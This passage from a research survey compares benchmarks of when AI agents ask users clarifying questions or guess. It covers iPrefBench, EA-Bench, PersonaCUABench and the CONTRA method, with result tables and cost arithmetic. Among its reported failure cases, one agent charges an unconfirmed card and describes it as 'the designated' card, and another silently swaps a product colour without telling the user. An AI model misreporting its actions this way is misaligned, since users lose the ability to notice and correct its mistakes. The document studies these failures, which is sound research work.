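| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
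| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 31.5% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

A task counts as fully right only if the agent completes every action and gets every detail right. An agent that books a table at the wrong time fails the task, even though it completed the action. This is why Opus completed 91.6% of the actions but got fewer than half of the tasks fully right.

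All seven agents did worse on the details they had to ask about, and they asked very little. Opus sent 46 messages in 130 tasks, and Gemini 3.7 Flash sent 11. Kimi K3 got 39.3% of the ask-only details right but asked about only 15.9% of them. The two figures are averaged differently, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Kimi K3 guessed some details correctly by luck.

When the agents did ask, a language model rated almost all of their messages specific and answerable. Their main lapse was sometimes leaving out options visible on the screen, such as the colors in stock. The agents' main difficulty was therefore deciding whether to ask, which HiL-Bench's scores couldn't separate from vague wording.

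Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *KnowU-Bench*, an earlier benchmark for Android phones. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors on personalized tasks, 93.8% were failures to clarify a preference or to apply it fully. But the benchmark didn't label which details the agent had to ask about, so we can't tell from the results which questions were necessary.

### How the agents went wrong

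Ning and colleagues read every failed run by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. Most contained at least one of four errors, which differ in where the answer was and whether the agent noticed that there was something to decide:

| | The agent didn't notice the choice | The agent noticed it and chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was in the log | It booked a table at a Japanese restaurant with no seating preference, though Jordan always picks one | It recorded a run as the "usual morning workout", though Jordan had switched to cycling |
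| Only Jordan knew | It accepted the dates an app had filled in for a round trip | It assumed that a ride "with friends" meant four people at most, when there were five |

The flight dates are the most worrying case because the agent meets no obstacle when a form is pre-filled. An agent can guard against this by treating every pre-filled value as an assumption and checking that the request or the log supports it before confirming. This check wouldn't have helped with the ride, where the agent knew the group size was missing. In such cases, Qwen often considered asking, then reasoned its way to a guess.

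A longer history doesn't solve this problem. Given the 50 events most relevant to a task, Qwen got 63% of the inferable details right, compared with 35% without any history. Adding the rest of the log didn't improve that result. Qwen also asked fewer needless questions when it had more history, but its recall fell from 33.6% with no history to 21.2% with the full log, apparently because it had also become more likely to guess about the present occasion. An agent that searches before it asks can find plenty of information about the user and fail to notice that the one detail it needs is missing.

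### Asking before starting

The researchers then added a separate step before the task. The agent read the request and the log, listed the details it couldn't settle from the log, and asked about each one. It could still ask more questions later.

| Agent | Setup | Tasks fully right | Ask-only details right | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Original | 39.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
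| Claude Sonnet 5 | Questions first | 53.8% | 82.0% | 85.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Original | 26.2% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Questions first | 35.4% | 65.0% | 69.0% | 60.9% |

With this step, Sonnet overtook Opus, which had worked without it. The low recall in the first experiment was therefore partly due to the instructions, since Sonnet could identify most of the missing details once it had to look for them.

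The improvement came with many more needless questions. Based on the percentages, Sonnet's requests rose from 48 to 226, and those that covered no new ask-only detail rose from 19 to 130. Sonnet got 19 more tasks fully right, so it made about six more needless requests for each additional success. Qwen made a little over three. Six extra questions are a small burden if they prevent booking a flight on the wrong dates, but most people wouldn't accept them for a grocery order.

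Some of those questions may also be reasonable, even though they lower the score. If an agent asks Jordan to confirm the usual restaurant before paying a deposit, the question counts against its precision because the answer was in the log.

Early questions worked much better here than in HiL-Bench's test without database access, because the agent had already read the log. But it hadn't opened the apps, so it couldn't know that a restaurant was full or a product was out of stock.

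### When habit is a poor guide

In 34 of the tasks, an agent that simply repeats what Jordan usually does will go wrong.

In 11 of them, the request contradicts the habit. For example, Jordan normally takes the cheapest kind of ride but asks for a premium car for a special trip. The agent should book the premium car without asking, because the request already specifies it.

In another 10, the habit has changed. Jordan used to run in the mornings, so the log contains many early runs. But in the two weeks before the request, Jordan recorded five early rides along the same coastal route and no runs. An agent asked to start "my usual morning workout" cited the frequent runs and started recording a run. It should have relied on the recent workouts instead of counting all of them. The researchers made the change obvious, but if Jordan had recorded only one ride, the agent would have had good reason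 to ask.

In the remaining 13, the preferred option isn't available. The log shows what Jordan wanted before, but usually not what Jordan would accept instead, so a detail that the agent could have inferred becomes a user-only question. Ning and colleagues describe three ways of getting this wrong:

- **Searching on.** Jordan wanted the ribeye steak from an earlier Costco order. The store no longer listed it, and the agent tried ten different searches until it ran out of steps with an empty cart. Jordan would have accepted a strip steak from another store.
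- **Substituting silently.** Jordan's cream-colored tumbler was out of stock. The agent ordered it in pink and didn't mention the color in its final message. Jordan would have taken black.
- **Leaving it out.** The agent couldn't find the orange chicken that Jordan buys in every Trader Joe's order, so it placed the order without it. Jordan would have accepted grilled chicken strips.

The agent that searched for the ribeye strictly followed the search-before-you-ask rule. After two or three searches returned nothing, it should have asked what Jordan would like instead.

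When an option was unavailable, the agents asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual, and all seven got more of the ask-only details right than they did overall. They did not improve this way when the request contradicted a habit or the habit had changed. In those tasks, they completed the actions about as well as usual but got fewer of the personal details right. Each group of tasks is small, so the size of these differences is uncertain. Still, an "out of stock" message plausibly prompts a question more reliably than a conflict between two parts of a log, because the agent has to notice the conflict for itself.

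### When history is evidence enough

Because the reviewers removed weak and mixed evidence, iPrefBench doesn't show how an agent should handle a history that only partly supports an answer. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to think about this. It trains a model to store each belief about the user with the evidence for it, the situations it covers and whether it still holds.

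Each field corresponds to a way a user's history can mislead. The evidence may be thin or indirect. A gift, for example, reveals little about the buyer's own taste. The belief may apply to only one occasion, as when a user orders oat milk for a single delivery. Or the user may have withdrawn a preference, for example by telling the assistant to stop considering their love of spicy food.

An agent can act on history without asking when the evidence is repeated, recent and from similar situations, and when a mistake would be easy to undo. If Jordan booked the same restaurant for nine of the last ten dinners, the agent should book it again. If Jordan had gone to one restaurant five times and another four times, "my usual restaurant" would be unclear, and the agent should name both and ask. If the restaurant keeps a large deposit when someone cancels, the agent should ask even in the nine-out-of-ten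 case.

Lu and colleagues report that agents using their records did better on two benchmarks than those using other memory systems. They scored the agents' answers and finished tasks, so the results don't show whether the records helped an agent decide when to ask its user.

The hardest evidence to weigh is an event that undermines an old habit without mentioning it. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, that they have broken a leg. An assistant planning next week's commute shouldn't suggest the bicycle. *STALE* contains 400 such scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing model tested, answered 55.2% of the questions about them correctly.

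Accuracy depended heavily on how the user phrased the question. When the old and new information concerned the same thing, such as a home address, Gemini was right 92% of the time if asked directly whether the old information still held, but only 30% of the time if the request assumed that it did. People's requests often contain such assumptions, and an agent has to check them even when the user seems sure. The strongest models in the test were from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

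Chao and colleagues also built a memory that compares each new event with the old beliefs it might affect. If an event casts doubt on a belief without supplying a replacement, the memory marks the current state as unknown. With this memory, the score of GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. They didn't test whether the agent then asked better questions, but when a state is marked unknown would be a natural time to ask the user. The broken leg, for example, rules out the bicycle but leaves open whether the user will take the bus or work from home.

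### Reusing an answer in a later session

An agent that keeps a user's answer to a question can look it up next time, so a user-only question becomes a discoverable fact. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps coding assistants. In one example, a user asks an assistant to "normalize" some data. This can mean scaling the values to a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, or expressing each as its distance from the average in standard deviations. This user always means the second, but an assistant without a record of earlier sessions has to ask every time or risk writing the wrong code.

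iPrefBench rewrites small programming problems from a standard collection as vague requests from invented users, each of whom leaves out the same kinds of information every time. It contains 600 coding sessions in 60 sets of ten. In each set, the first five sessions, including the user's clarifications, served as the history, and the last five were the test. Twelve models attempted the test sessions with and without the history. Each had up to eight turns to ask questions and produce working code.

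On average, the history raised the share of sessions solved in the first reply by 15.6 percentage points and the share solved within eight turns by 6.8 points, and the models needed 0.81 fewer turns. Most of the benefit therefore came from skipping questions, since the models would often have reached the right code eventually without the history. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, solving 60.3% of the sessions in its first reply with the history and 24.3% without it. The first-reply score doesn't separate an inference from a lucky guess, because either produces working code.

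Xu and colleagues then checked whether the models had learned about the particular user. They replaced the history with the same number of sessions from other users. In a further test, a second model read the user's own history first and judged whether it contained enough evidence to act on. If so, it pointed the assistant to the most useful session. If not, it told the assistant what was still unclear. The share of sessions solved in the first reply was as follows:

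| Model | No history | Other users' history | Same user's history | Same user's history, checked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% | 29.0% | 31.0% | 44.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7% | 34.7% | 46.7% | 51.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3% | 15.7% | 17.7% | 18.3% |

GPT-5.5 gained almost as much from strangers' sessions as from the user's own. It may have learned from them what kind of task to expect, or just that it should write code sooner. GLM-5.2 gained 12 points more from the user's own history than from strangers'. The average gain of 15.6 points therefore overstates how much the models learned about individual users. The check helped all three models, although DeepSeek barely benefited from any history.

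How an agent stores the earlier sessions also matters. Two general memory systems, which extract facts or organize notes, mostly did worse than giving the assistant all five sessions. With longer histories, the raw record may work less well. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) built 15 developer profiles from 453 real coding sessions and gave agents 20 past sessions with each developer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could search these sessions itself, the share of tasks it solved fell from 18.7% to 14.4%. With Claude Sonnet 4, adding a second agent that summarized the developer's preferences raised the share from 18.1% to 59.7%, though the paper's introduction gives 13.5% and 57.4%.

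Zhou and colleagues also varied the patience of their simulated developers. Some answer only one question at a time and may refuse to reply if the agent asks too many. An agent can also infer from past sessions how many questions someone will put up with. In a three-week trial, 17 professional developers accepted 74% of the second agent's 174 suggestions outright and another 12% with changes. The trial had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the agent helped the developers work faster or answer fewer questions.

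A record of everything a user has answered is also sensitive. Zhou and colleagues recommend getting users' consent for it and letting them see and delete its contents. Deleting it is a reasonable choice, though the user will have to answer some questions again.

The invented users in Xu and colleagues' experiment never change what they mean, so the experiment provides little evidence about when a saved answer expires. An agent should therefore save the circumstances along with the answer, as it should when it writes a preference in a project file. For example, "Normalize means standard deviations in the survey project, confirmed in May" is better than "Normalize means standard deviations", which is too broad. If the same person later asks the agent to normalize a set of photographs, where a range of 0 to 1 is common, the agent can see that the earlier answer may not apply.

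## EA-Bench and PersonaCUABench: needless questions, unsupported guesses and unreliable answers

Office files are messier than the tidied histories in iPrefBench. Some are irrelevant to the task, some lack an important fact, and some contradict each other. *EA-Bench* (Wan, Xu and Zhao, 2026) tests nine models on all three problems. It contains 232 versions of 63 tasks, such as splitting household bills, rescheduling meetings and auditing suppliers. Each task has one version with complete information. The other 169 versions have missing facts, distracting material, contradictions, or a combination of these.

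To decide what to change, the researchers drew each task as a chart of steps, with arrows showing which steps depend on which. In one task, the agent buys supplies for a camping trip. It reads the list of supplies, reads emails in which Sam and other friends promise to bring some of them, subtracts the promised items and orders the rest. If the researchers hide Sam's final promise, the agent has to ask or guess what to order. They used AI-assisted checks to test whether an agent could infer the hidden fact from the files, and human experts rejected versions that didn't resemble mistakes real users make.

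The 33 easy tasks involve everyday apps and office records, and an agent passes or fails each one. The 30 hard tasks are professional jobs, such as preparing a cost estimate for a bridge, and are scored out of 100. A simulated user answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts.

### Counting excess questions

Wan and colleagues measure needless questions by subtraction:

Excess requests = facts the agent asked for − fewest facts it needed from the user

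As in iPrefBench, one message can contain several requests. The minimum number of facts the agent needs can be lower than the number missing, because one answer may make another irrelevant. If the user cancels a purchase, for example, the agent no longer needs to know which card to charge.

In one case, GPT-6 Astra had to update a record of shared electricity costs. The task file listed a credit against one of the bills as "currently effective". Astra still asked the user, "Has this credit been confirmed and applied, or is it still pending?" It asked the user for one fact and needed none, so its excess was 1 − 0 = +1. Astra passed the task, so a score based only on the result would not have reflected the needless question.

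| Agent | What it asked, although the files had the answer | Facts requested | Facts needed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Whether the credit was in effect | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Kimi K3 | Which address to use for a friend's delivery | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| HY4 | How long the rescheduled meetings should last, and whether to notify people | 4 | 2 | +2 |

An agent that needs three facts and asks for one has an excess of −2. Averages can mislead because a run with +2 and a run with −2 average to zero. Wan and colleagues therefore plot positive and negative values separately, but the same cancellation can happen within a single run. An agent that asks a needless question about the credit and doesn't ask the necessary one about the payment card scores zero, the same as an agent that asks only about the card. Question recall and question precision would distinguish the two agents, because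 both measures would be 0% for the first and 100% for the second.

### More guessing than pestering

On the easy tasks, imperfect information reduced accuracy by 5.3 to 24.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Averaged over all nine models, accuracy fell by about 19 points when facts were missing, 15 when documents conflicted, and 28 when a task had more than one problem. Distracting material barely affected accuracy. Tool calls rose by 14.4% to 71.5% across the models, and the agents requested an average of 1.4 facts, up from about zero.

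Needless questions like the one about the credit were rare. When the agents had complete information, eight of the nine averaged close to zero requests per task, and Astra averaged 0.2. Astra also came closest to asking for what it lacked. At the four levels of missing information, it requested an average of 1.0, 2.1, 3.1 and 4.0 facts, while Qwen 3.8 Max requested 0.4, 1.0, 1.0 and 3.0. The highest level contains only one task.

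Guessing was more common. Under imperfect information, 22.7% of the successful outputs on the easy tasks were what Wan and colleagues call ungrounded, meaning that the agent got the right result without obtaining all the facts it needed from the files or the user. The label covers agents that never opened a relevant file and agents that made up the user's choice. The models differed widely. Over all the easy versions, Astra passed 82.3% of the time and had the necessary facts in 81.0%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 59.2% of the time but had the facts in only about 44%.

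The share of lucky successes can be much higher. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents receive images from the user's point of view and must pick an item on a website. Reviewers read the successful runs to see what each agent knew when it chose. In 55 of the 64 successes by the models Terra, Gemini and Doubao, the agent chose while at least two items still fitted the request. Only three followed an answer from the user.

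In EA-Bench, all nine models asked, on average, for fewer facts than they needed in their failed runs. Some models also made more tool calls than necessary in those runs, while others made fewer, so the extra calls didn't make up for missing questions. This doesn't prove that more questions would have rescued those runs, because an agent that gives up early also asks less.

The hard tasks are less informative. Except for Astra, the models asked the user essentially nothing, but most of them scored so low even with complete information that removing a fact couldn't lower their scores much. Astra scored 55.9 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 came next with 15.0. Gemini 3.5 Flash used nearly all of its 100 permitted actions on an average task and scored zero.

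### When documents disagree

Three agents in EA-Bench met a contradiction, chose a side and failed, although each had passed the version with complete information:

- Sam had promised to bring sleeping pads on a condition, and GPT-5.5 had to decide whether to count the promise. It didn't, and ordered four pads.
- Astra had to create a task if a measurement crossed a limit, which depended on whether a pending revision of the figures was accepted. It ignored the revision and created nothing.
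- HY4 had to pay with the card the user had chosen. It charged a card that the user hadn't confirmed and reported using "the designated Discover card".

None of them asked. GPT-5.5 and Astra at least disclosed their assumptions, so an attentive user could have caught the mistake, though in GPT-5.5's case only after it had placed the order. HY4 presented its guess as the user's own decision, which is harder to catch.

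The agent needs to know which source has authority, and a document's date is only sometimes evidence of that. A revision is newer than the figures it would replace, but those figures may still apply until somebody accepts the revision, so taking the most recent document wouldn't have solved Astra's problem.

Sometimes an agent can resolve conflicting information by reading more. In *Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark of questions about company records, two sales systems list the same deal with different amounts. The agent has to find evidence in the records of which system the company relies on, so if it asks the user as soon as it sees the two amounts, it has stopped searching too early. In other questions, the evidence is the date a project stopped changing or the date a quoted price expires.

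The user can also settle one type of conflict in advance. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding a sentence to the agent's instructions, telling it to follow the conventions in the code when the documentation disagrees and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply. With this sentence, the two agents tested reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs. The user can then correct the documentation. The rule will sometimes be wrong, for example when the documentation describes a new convention that nobody has applied yet, but the report gives the user a chance to notice.

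If the files contain neither evidence of authority nor a rule, more reading can't help. Suppose the README requires the complete tests for any change to prices, while AGENTS.md allows the quick tests for small fixes. The rounding fix in the shop's software is both. The rule that the nearest AGENTS.md file takes precedence doesn't apply, because it covers only conflicts between those files. The agent can check how developers handled earlier price fixes. If it finds none, it should ask:

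> The README requires the complete tests for any change to prices, but AGENTS.md allows the quick tests for small fixes. This is a small fix to prices, and I found no earlier example. Which should I run?

By quoting both rules, the agent shows the developer that there is something to decide and which file to correct afterward.

Sometimes the user can't resolve a conflict either. In a case from *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), a parent asks for help with medication instructions for her daughter's daycare. The clinic's record rules out ibuprofen, but the parent reports that the pediatrician recommended it and suspects that the clinic mixed up two patients. If the agent asks the parent which is right, she will only repeat her account. Under the benchmark, the agent should avoid choosing and have the pediatrician and the daycare reconcile their records first.

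### What 609 questions were about

EA-Bench's simulated user knows the right answers, but the one in *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is less reliable. *PersonaCUABench* tested nine models on 74 tasks in a web browser, such as ordering food, booking travel or hiring a freelancer. The simulated user plays a character, perhaps a retired person in no hurry or a manager with a deadline, and puts the original instruction into that character's words. The character may leave out details or add conditions. On average, the agents met 69% of a task's requirements when given the original instruction and 44% when given a character's version.

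The agents could ask up to five questions per run, but they asked only 609, fewer than one for every four runs. Of these, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Astra asked the most questions, 158, but only 15% of them addressed an omission, compared with 42% of the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked.

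Some of the questions counted in the 53% weren't needless, because the user had asked for them. Some characters wanted to review the result before the agent sent or bought anything. On tasks that involved sending or buying, the agents asked a question in 78% of the runs where the user had requested a review, mostly to confirm.

The split is also less exact than it looks, because it depends on a model's judgments of what the user had already mentioned. Two human annotators agreed with the model on 85% and 88% of requirements, but the model marked 83% of requirements as mentioned, so much of that agreement could be chance.

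Agents often failed to meet an omitted requirement even after asking about it. On tasks that involved finding information, they met the requirement in 10 of the 33 cases where they asked (30%), compared with 61% for the same requirements when they had the original instruction. They did better on tasks that involved taking an action, meeting the requirement in 14 of 20 cases (70%).

Most of the loss had other causes. In 59.9% of the runs that scored lower with a character's wording, the agent tried to do what the user asked but got at least one requirement wrong. Only 17.1% of these runs lost points purely because of something the user never mentioned. Even in those runs, a question can help only if the agent acts correctly on the reply.

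### Forcing an agent to ask

Li and colleagues then reran all the tasks with Astra and required it to ask at least one question before it acted. The 95% interval shows the range of changes that are reasonably compatible with the data:

| Runs | Requirements met, original → forced | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information, original instruction (38) | 76.2% → 77.6% | +1.3 | −3.0 to +5.4 |
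| Finding information, character's wording (152) | 58.2% → 54.9% | −3.2 | −6.5 to +0.1 |
| Taking an action, original instruction (36) | 58.3% → 47.2% | −11.1 | −25.0 to 0.0 |
| Taking an action, character's wording (144) | 27.8% → 28.5% | +0.7 | −4.2 to +5.6 |
| All runs with a character's wording (296) | 43.4% → 42.1% | −1.3 | −4.2 to +1.8 |

Across all the characters' requests, the interval runs from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 1.8, so a large improvement is unlikely. Astra asked an average of 2.4 questions and took 9.5 more steps per run. On the information tasks, the share of requirements the user mentioned at any point didn't rise either (75.7% before, 74.0% after), so the extra questions didn't bring out what the user had left unsaid.

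The largest drop was on actions with the original instruction, which was already complete. Five runs went from passing to failing, and one went from failing to passing. In the five failures, the simulated user added a condition that wasn't in the instruction, such as confirming by message before hiring someone. Astra followed the condition and never submitted anything. The result is only suggestive, since there were 36 runs and the interval reaches zero, but it shows how a needless question can do more harm than a brief interruption.

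Asking before the task helped in iPrefBench, but its agent had to ask about each detail it couldn't settle from the log, and the simulated user had the right answers. Astra only had to ask something. The models and tasks also differed, but "ask about each detail you can't find" is a much better instruction than "ask at least one question".

### When the user is the worse source

In one PersonaCUABench task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four characters answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. With the original instruction, the agent didn't ask and passed. The agent could have read the year on the site instead of relying on the user's answer.

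This example is somewhat artificial, because the website was a replica with fixed data. Someone booking on a real site would usually know what year it is, but people do misremember version numbers, dates and settings. According to Li and colleagues, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task, and runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. In 78% of the answers, the simulated user added details that weren't in the task. This is less bad than it sounds, because its instructions told it to answer plausibly when the task didn't settle a question, and real users also have wishes that aren't specified in a benchmark.

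*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists "trusting unverified user reports" among the ways agents fail. An agent starts troubleshooting from a user's loose description of a device's state, although it has a diagnostic tool that could check. The paper also lists agents that ask the user for help because they wrongly believe they lack a tool. A user may not correct an agent's mistaken assumption, so silence is weak evidence that the assumption was right.

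Users decide what they want, but they can be wrong about what a file or website contains. When a user's answer concerns something the agent can inspect, the agent should check the answer before relying on it. If the answer conflicts with what the agent finds, the agent should show the user the evidence and ask, for example, "You said 2026, but the site only offers dates in 2024. Is this the right site?" It shouldn't silently correct the user, who may have noticed a problem with the site.

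A preference can also be based on a mistaken belief. Suppose the developer chooses the complete tests because they remember the tests taking ten minutes, but the log shows that the last run took an hour. The choice is still theirs, but the agent should tell them this before it starts paying for servers.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

A simulated user makes controlled comparisons possible. Li and colleagues could give Astra the same 370 opening requests twice and change only the rule about asking. They couldn't have done that with people, who would remember the first conversation. But the results are much weaker evidence of how people behave.

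*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and more alike. They objected less when a conversation went wrong, and many rated the agents more favorably than people did. They also gave more information at the start, so an agent that rarely asks questions may look better in a simulation than it would with people.

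Changing the model that simulates the user can also change an agent's success rate, by up to 9 percentage points in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). The study used customer-service tasks for an online shop and included participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Compared with results from real people, simulation overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. It was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American English. An average over all users can hide this, so developers whose customers speak these varieties have particular reason to test with people.

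The simulated users' satisfaction scores are doubtful too. Two people rated the results of 22 PersonaCUABench tasks on the same five-point scale, and their scores matched the simulated users' exactly only about 37% of the time. They were within one point almost 80% of the time.

Most simulated users are also too reliable to test whether an agent checks their answers. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026) includes one that is deliberately unreliable. Depending on the scenario, it gives part of the answer, relies on memory, consults an outdated record or reports two conflicting values, and it usually corrects itself if the agent asks again. However, it labels its doubtful answers "UNVERIFIED" or "CONFLICTING". The characters who named the wrong year gave no such warning, and people who are mistaken seldom do. A harder test would have the simulated user state a wrong fact confidently and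 leave the right one where the agent could find it. Only conversations with real users could still show how often people make such mistakes.

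## Methods for deciding when to stop searching and ask

An agent can get a wrong answer from a file or a user, and consulting either takes time. It could use simple arithmetic to weigh the risk of error and the time required. The following rule is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

### One place to search

Suppose a search costs s and finds the answer with probability p, and asking the user costs a. An agent that asks immediately pays a. An agent that searches first always pays s, and also pays a if the search fails, so its average cost is s + (1 − p) × a. Searching first is cheaper if

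s < p × a

Say the agent needs the test command. Searching the README takes 20 seconds and has a 60% chance of success (p). An interruption takes 5 minutes of the developer's time (a), including the time to get back to their own work. The agent should search because p × a is 0.6 × 300 = 180 seconds, which is more than the 20 seconds the search takes. Searching first takes 20 + 0.4 × 300 = 140 seconds on average, compared with 300 for asking immediately.

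But the answer it finds may be wrong. If that happens with probability e and causes a loss L, the condition becomes

s < p × (a − e × L)

With a 5% chance of error and a loss of two hours, e × L is 6 minutes, which is more than the 5-minute interruption. The right-hand side is then negative (−36 seconds), so even an instant search would be worse than asking. Searching first takes 356 seconds on average, compared with 300 for asking.

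Two hours is far too much for a wrong test command, which usually fails at once. Two hours is more realistic for an outdated rule about which tests to run, because the agent may follow the rule without noticing a problem.

The formula also assumes that the user is always right. If the user is wrong with probability u, and a wrong answer causes the same loss, e − u replaces e. When the user and the file are equally unreliable, the errors cancel and the agent should search first after all.

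### Several places to search

With several sources, the agent should start with the one that offers the best chance of success per second, p / s. It should stop and ask when the next source costs more than p × a. Ignoring errors, and assuming that each source's chance of success doesn't depend on the others, the search for the test command might look like this:

| Source | Cost (s) | Chance of success (p) | Chance per second (p / s) | Most it is worth spending (p × a) |
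|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | 5 seconds | 50% | 10% | 150 seconds |
| README | 10 seconds | 30% | 3% | 90 seconds |
| Past bug reports | 60 seconds | 25% | 0.4% | 75 seconds |
| Full project history | 600 seconds | 20% | 0.03% | 60 seconds |

The agent should try the first three sources and then ask, which takes about 110 seconds on average. If it also read the full history before asking, the average would rise to about 250 seconds. Unlike Raymond and Moen's seven steps, this order changes with the effort each source takes.

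In practice the sources are rarely independent. Each failed search makes it more likely that nobody wrote the answer down. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is recorded, and that each 20-second search would find a recorded answer 60% of the time. The first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 17%, the third 8% and the fourth less than 4%. The third is barely worthwhile, because an 8% chance of saving 5 minutes is worth about 25 seconds, but the fourth is worth only 11 seconds. The agent should therefore ask after three failed searches, whereas the agent that looked for a ribeye steak in iPrefBench tried ten searches.

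### Asking or guessing

The agent can also guess. If its guess has a probability g of being wrong, guessing costs g × L on average, so it should ask if

a < g × L

If asking would interrupt the user for 5 minutes and a wrong guess would lose two hours, the agent should ask when its guess has more than a 1 in 24 chance of being wrong. If a wrong guess would take only ten minutes to fix, the agent should ask only when the guess is more likely wrong than right.

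A good guess also limits how long the agent should search. In the bicycle shop's app, "/login" might have a 10% chance of being the wrong address for the login page, and correcting it might take two minutes. Guessing then leads to an average of 12 seconds of correction time, so a 20-second search isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to succeed.

Current agents don't seem to weigh L in this way. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent setups, including Claude Code and Codex, on 69 kinds of task in running software systems. The researchers varied how clearly the request identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do. Ambiguous requests were the main reason agents acted on the wrong target. Signs that a mistake would have wide effects made little difference.

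### Measuring doubt

To use these rules, an agent has to estimate how likely its guess is to be wrong. The simplest way is to have the language model state a number. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the agent to rate the request from 0 to 1 before each action. A rating of 0 means the request has exactly one correct solution, and 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they didn't mention. The agent must ask the user if its rating reaches a fixed threshold. This threshold doesn't depend on the loss from a wrong guess, so it is the same for a login page's address as for a payment.

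In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) use a separate agent to spot missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system solved 69.4% of underspecified programming tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

An agent can also check whether a request is ambiguous by running code. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) has a model write several programs from the same request and run them on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the model compares the programs and writes questions about the difference. For a request to sort a list, some programs might put the smallest item first and others the largest. When ten people answered the questions, GPT-4's success rate on a set of short Python problems rose from 71.0% to 80.8%.

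Programs can also differ because one of them has a bug, in which case ClarifyGPT asks a needless question. If the model makes the same assumption every time, the programs can agree and ClarifyGPT asks nothing. HiL-Bench suggests that this second problem is common, since models tend to fill gaps in programming tasks with the usual choice.

### CONTRA

Fang and colleagues designed CONTRA to test each possible question separately. It works in five steps:

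1. A model proposes questions about the request until two rounds in a row add nothing new. It writes two plausible answers to each.
2. It drops questions that have nothing to do with what the program must do, and questions that the request already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs based on one answer and three based on the other. It runs all six on at least seven shared inputs.
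4. It keeps the question if the two groups give different outputs for at least one input. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs in a group agree on it, so a bug in one program has less influence.
5. It asks one of the questions it kept, then uses the reply to choose another or stop.

Suppose the request is to round prices to whole cents. One question is whether exactly half a cent should round up or to the nearest even number. For 2.5 cents, programs that round up return 3 and programs that round to the nearest even number return 2, so CONTRA keeps the question. Another question is whether to round the prices one at a time or all together. The programs return the same prices either way, so CONTRA drops it.

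Fang and colleagues compared the methods on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones from *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026). Each method could ask up to five questions per task, and a repeated question counted as needless. These are averages over four models:

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides for itself | 19.3% | 41.6% | 25.3% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 23.6% | 33.0% | 27.3% |
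| ClarifyGPT | 28.3% | 16.6% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 38.0% | 45.4% | 41.2% |

ClarifyGPT found more of the needed questions than Ask-or-Assume, but about five in six of its questions were unnecessary. CONTRA did best on all three measures but still missed most of the needed questions.

The last step improved precision the most. When the researchers removed it from the version that used GPT-5-mini, precision fell from 36.2% to 21.0%, probably because one reply often settles several questions. When they removed the test programs instead, precision fell to 28.0%, but recall rose from 34.6% to 38.9%. Running the programs therefore removes some necessary questions along with the needless ones.

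Better questions improved the finished code only slightly. Of GPT-5.5's programs for incomplete tasks, 64.6% were correct with CONTRA and 62.5% were correct when the model decided for itself what to ask. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 57.3% and 56.1%. The models may have guessed many of the missing details correctly, or failed to use the answers they received.

CONTRA would also discard the question about the two sets of tests, because both choices leave the program's behavior unchanged, even though one takes an hour on rented servers. It treats all differences in behavior alike, whether they affect a rare input or every customer's bill.

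### Value of information

Decision theory has a measure of how much an answer matters. The value of information is the improvement an agent can expect in its result if it learns the answer before acting. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a method called REVOIR on this idea. In its simplest form, the agent compares two quantities:

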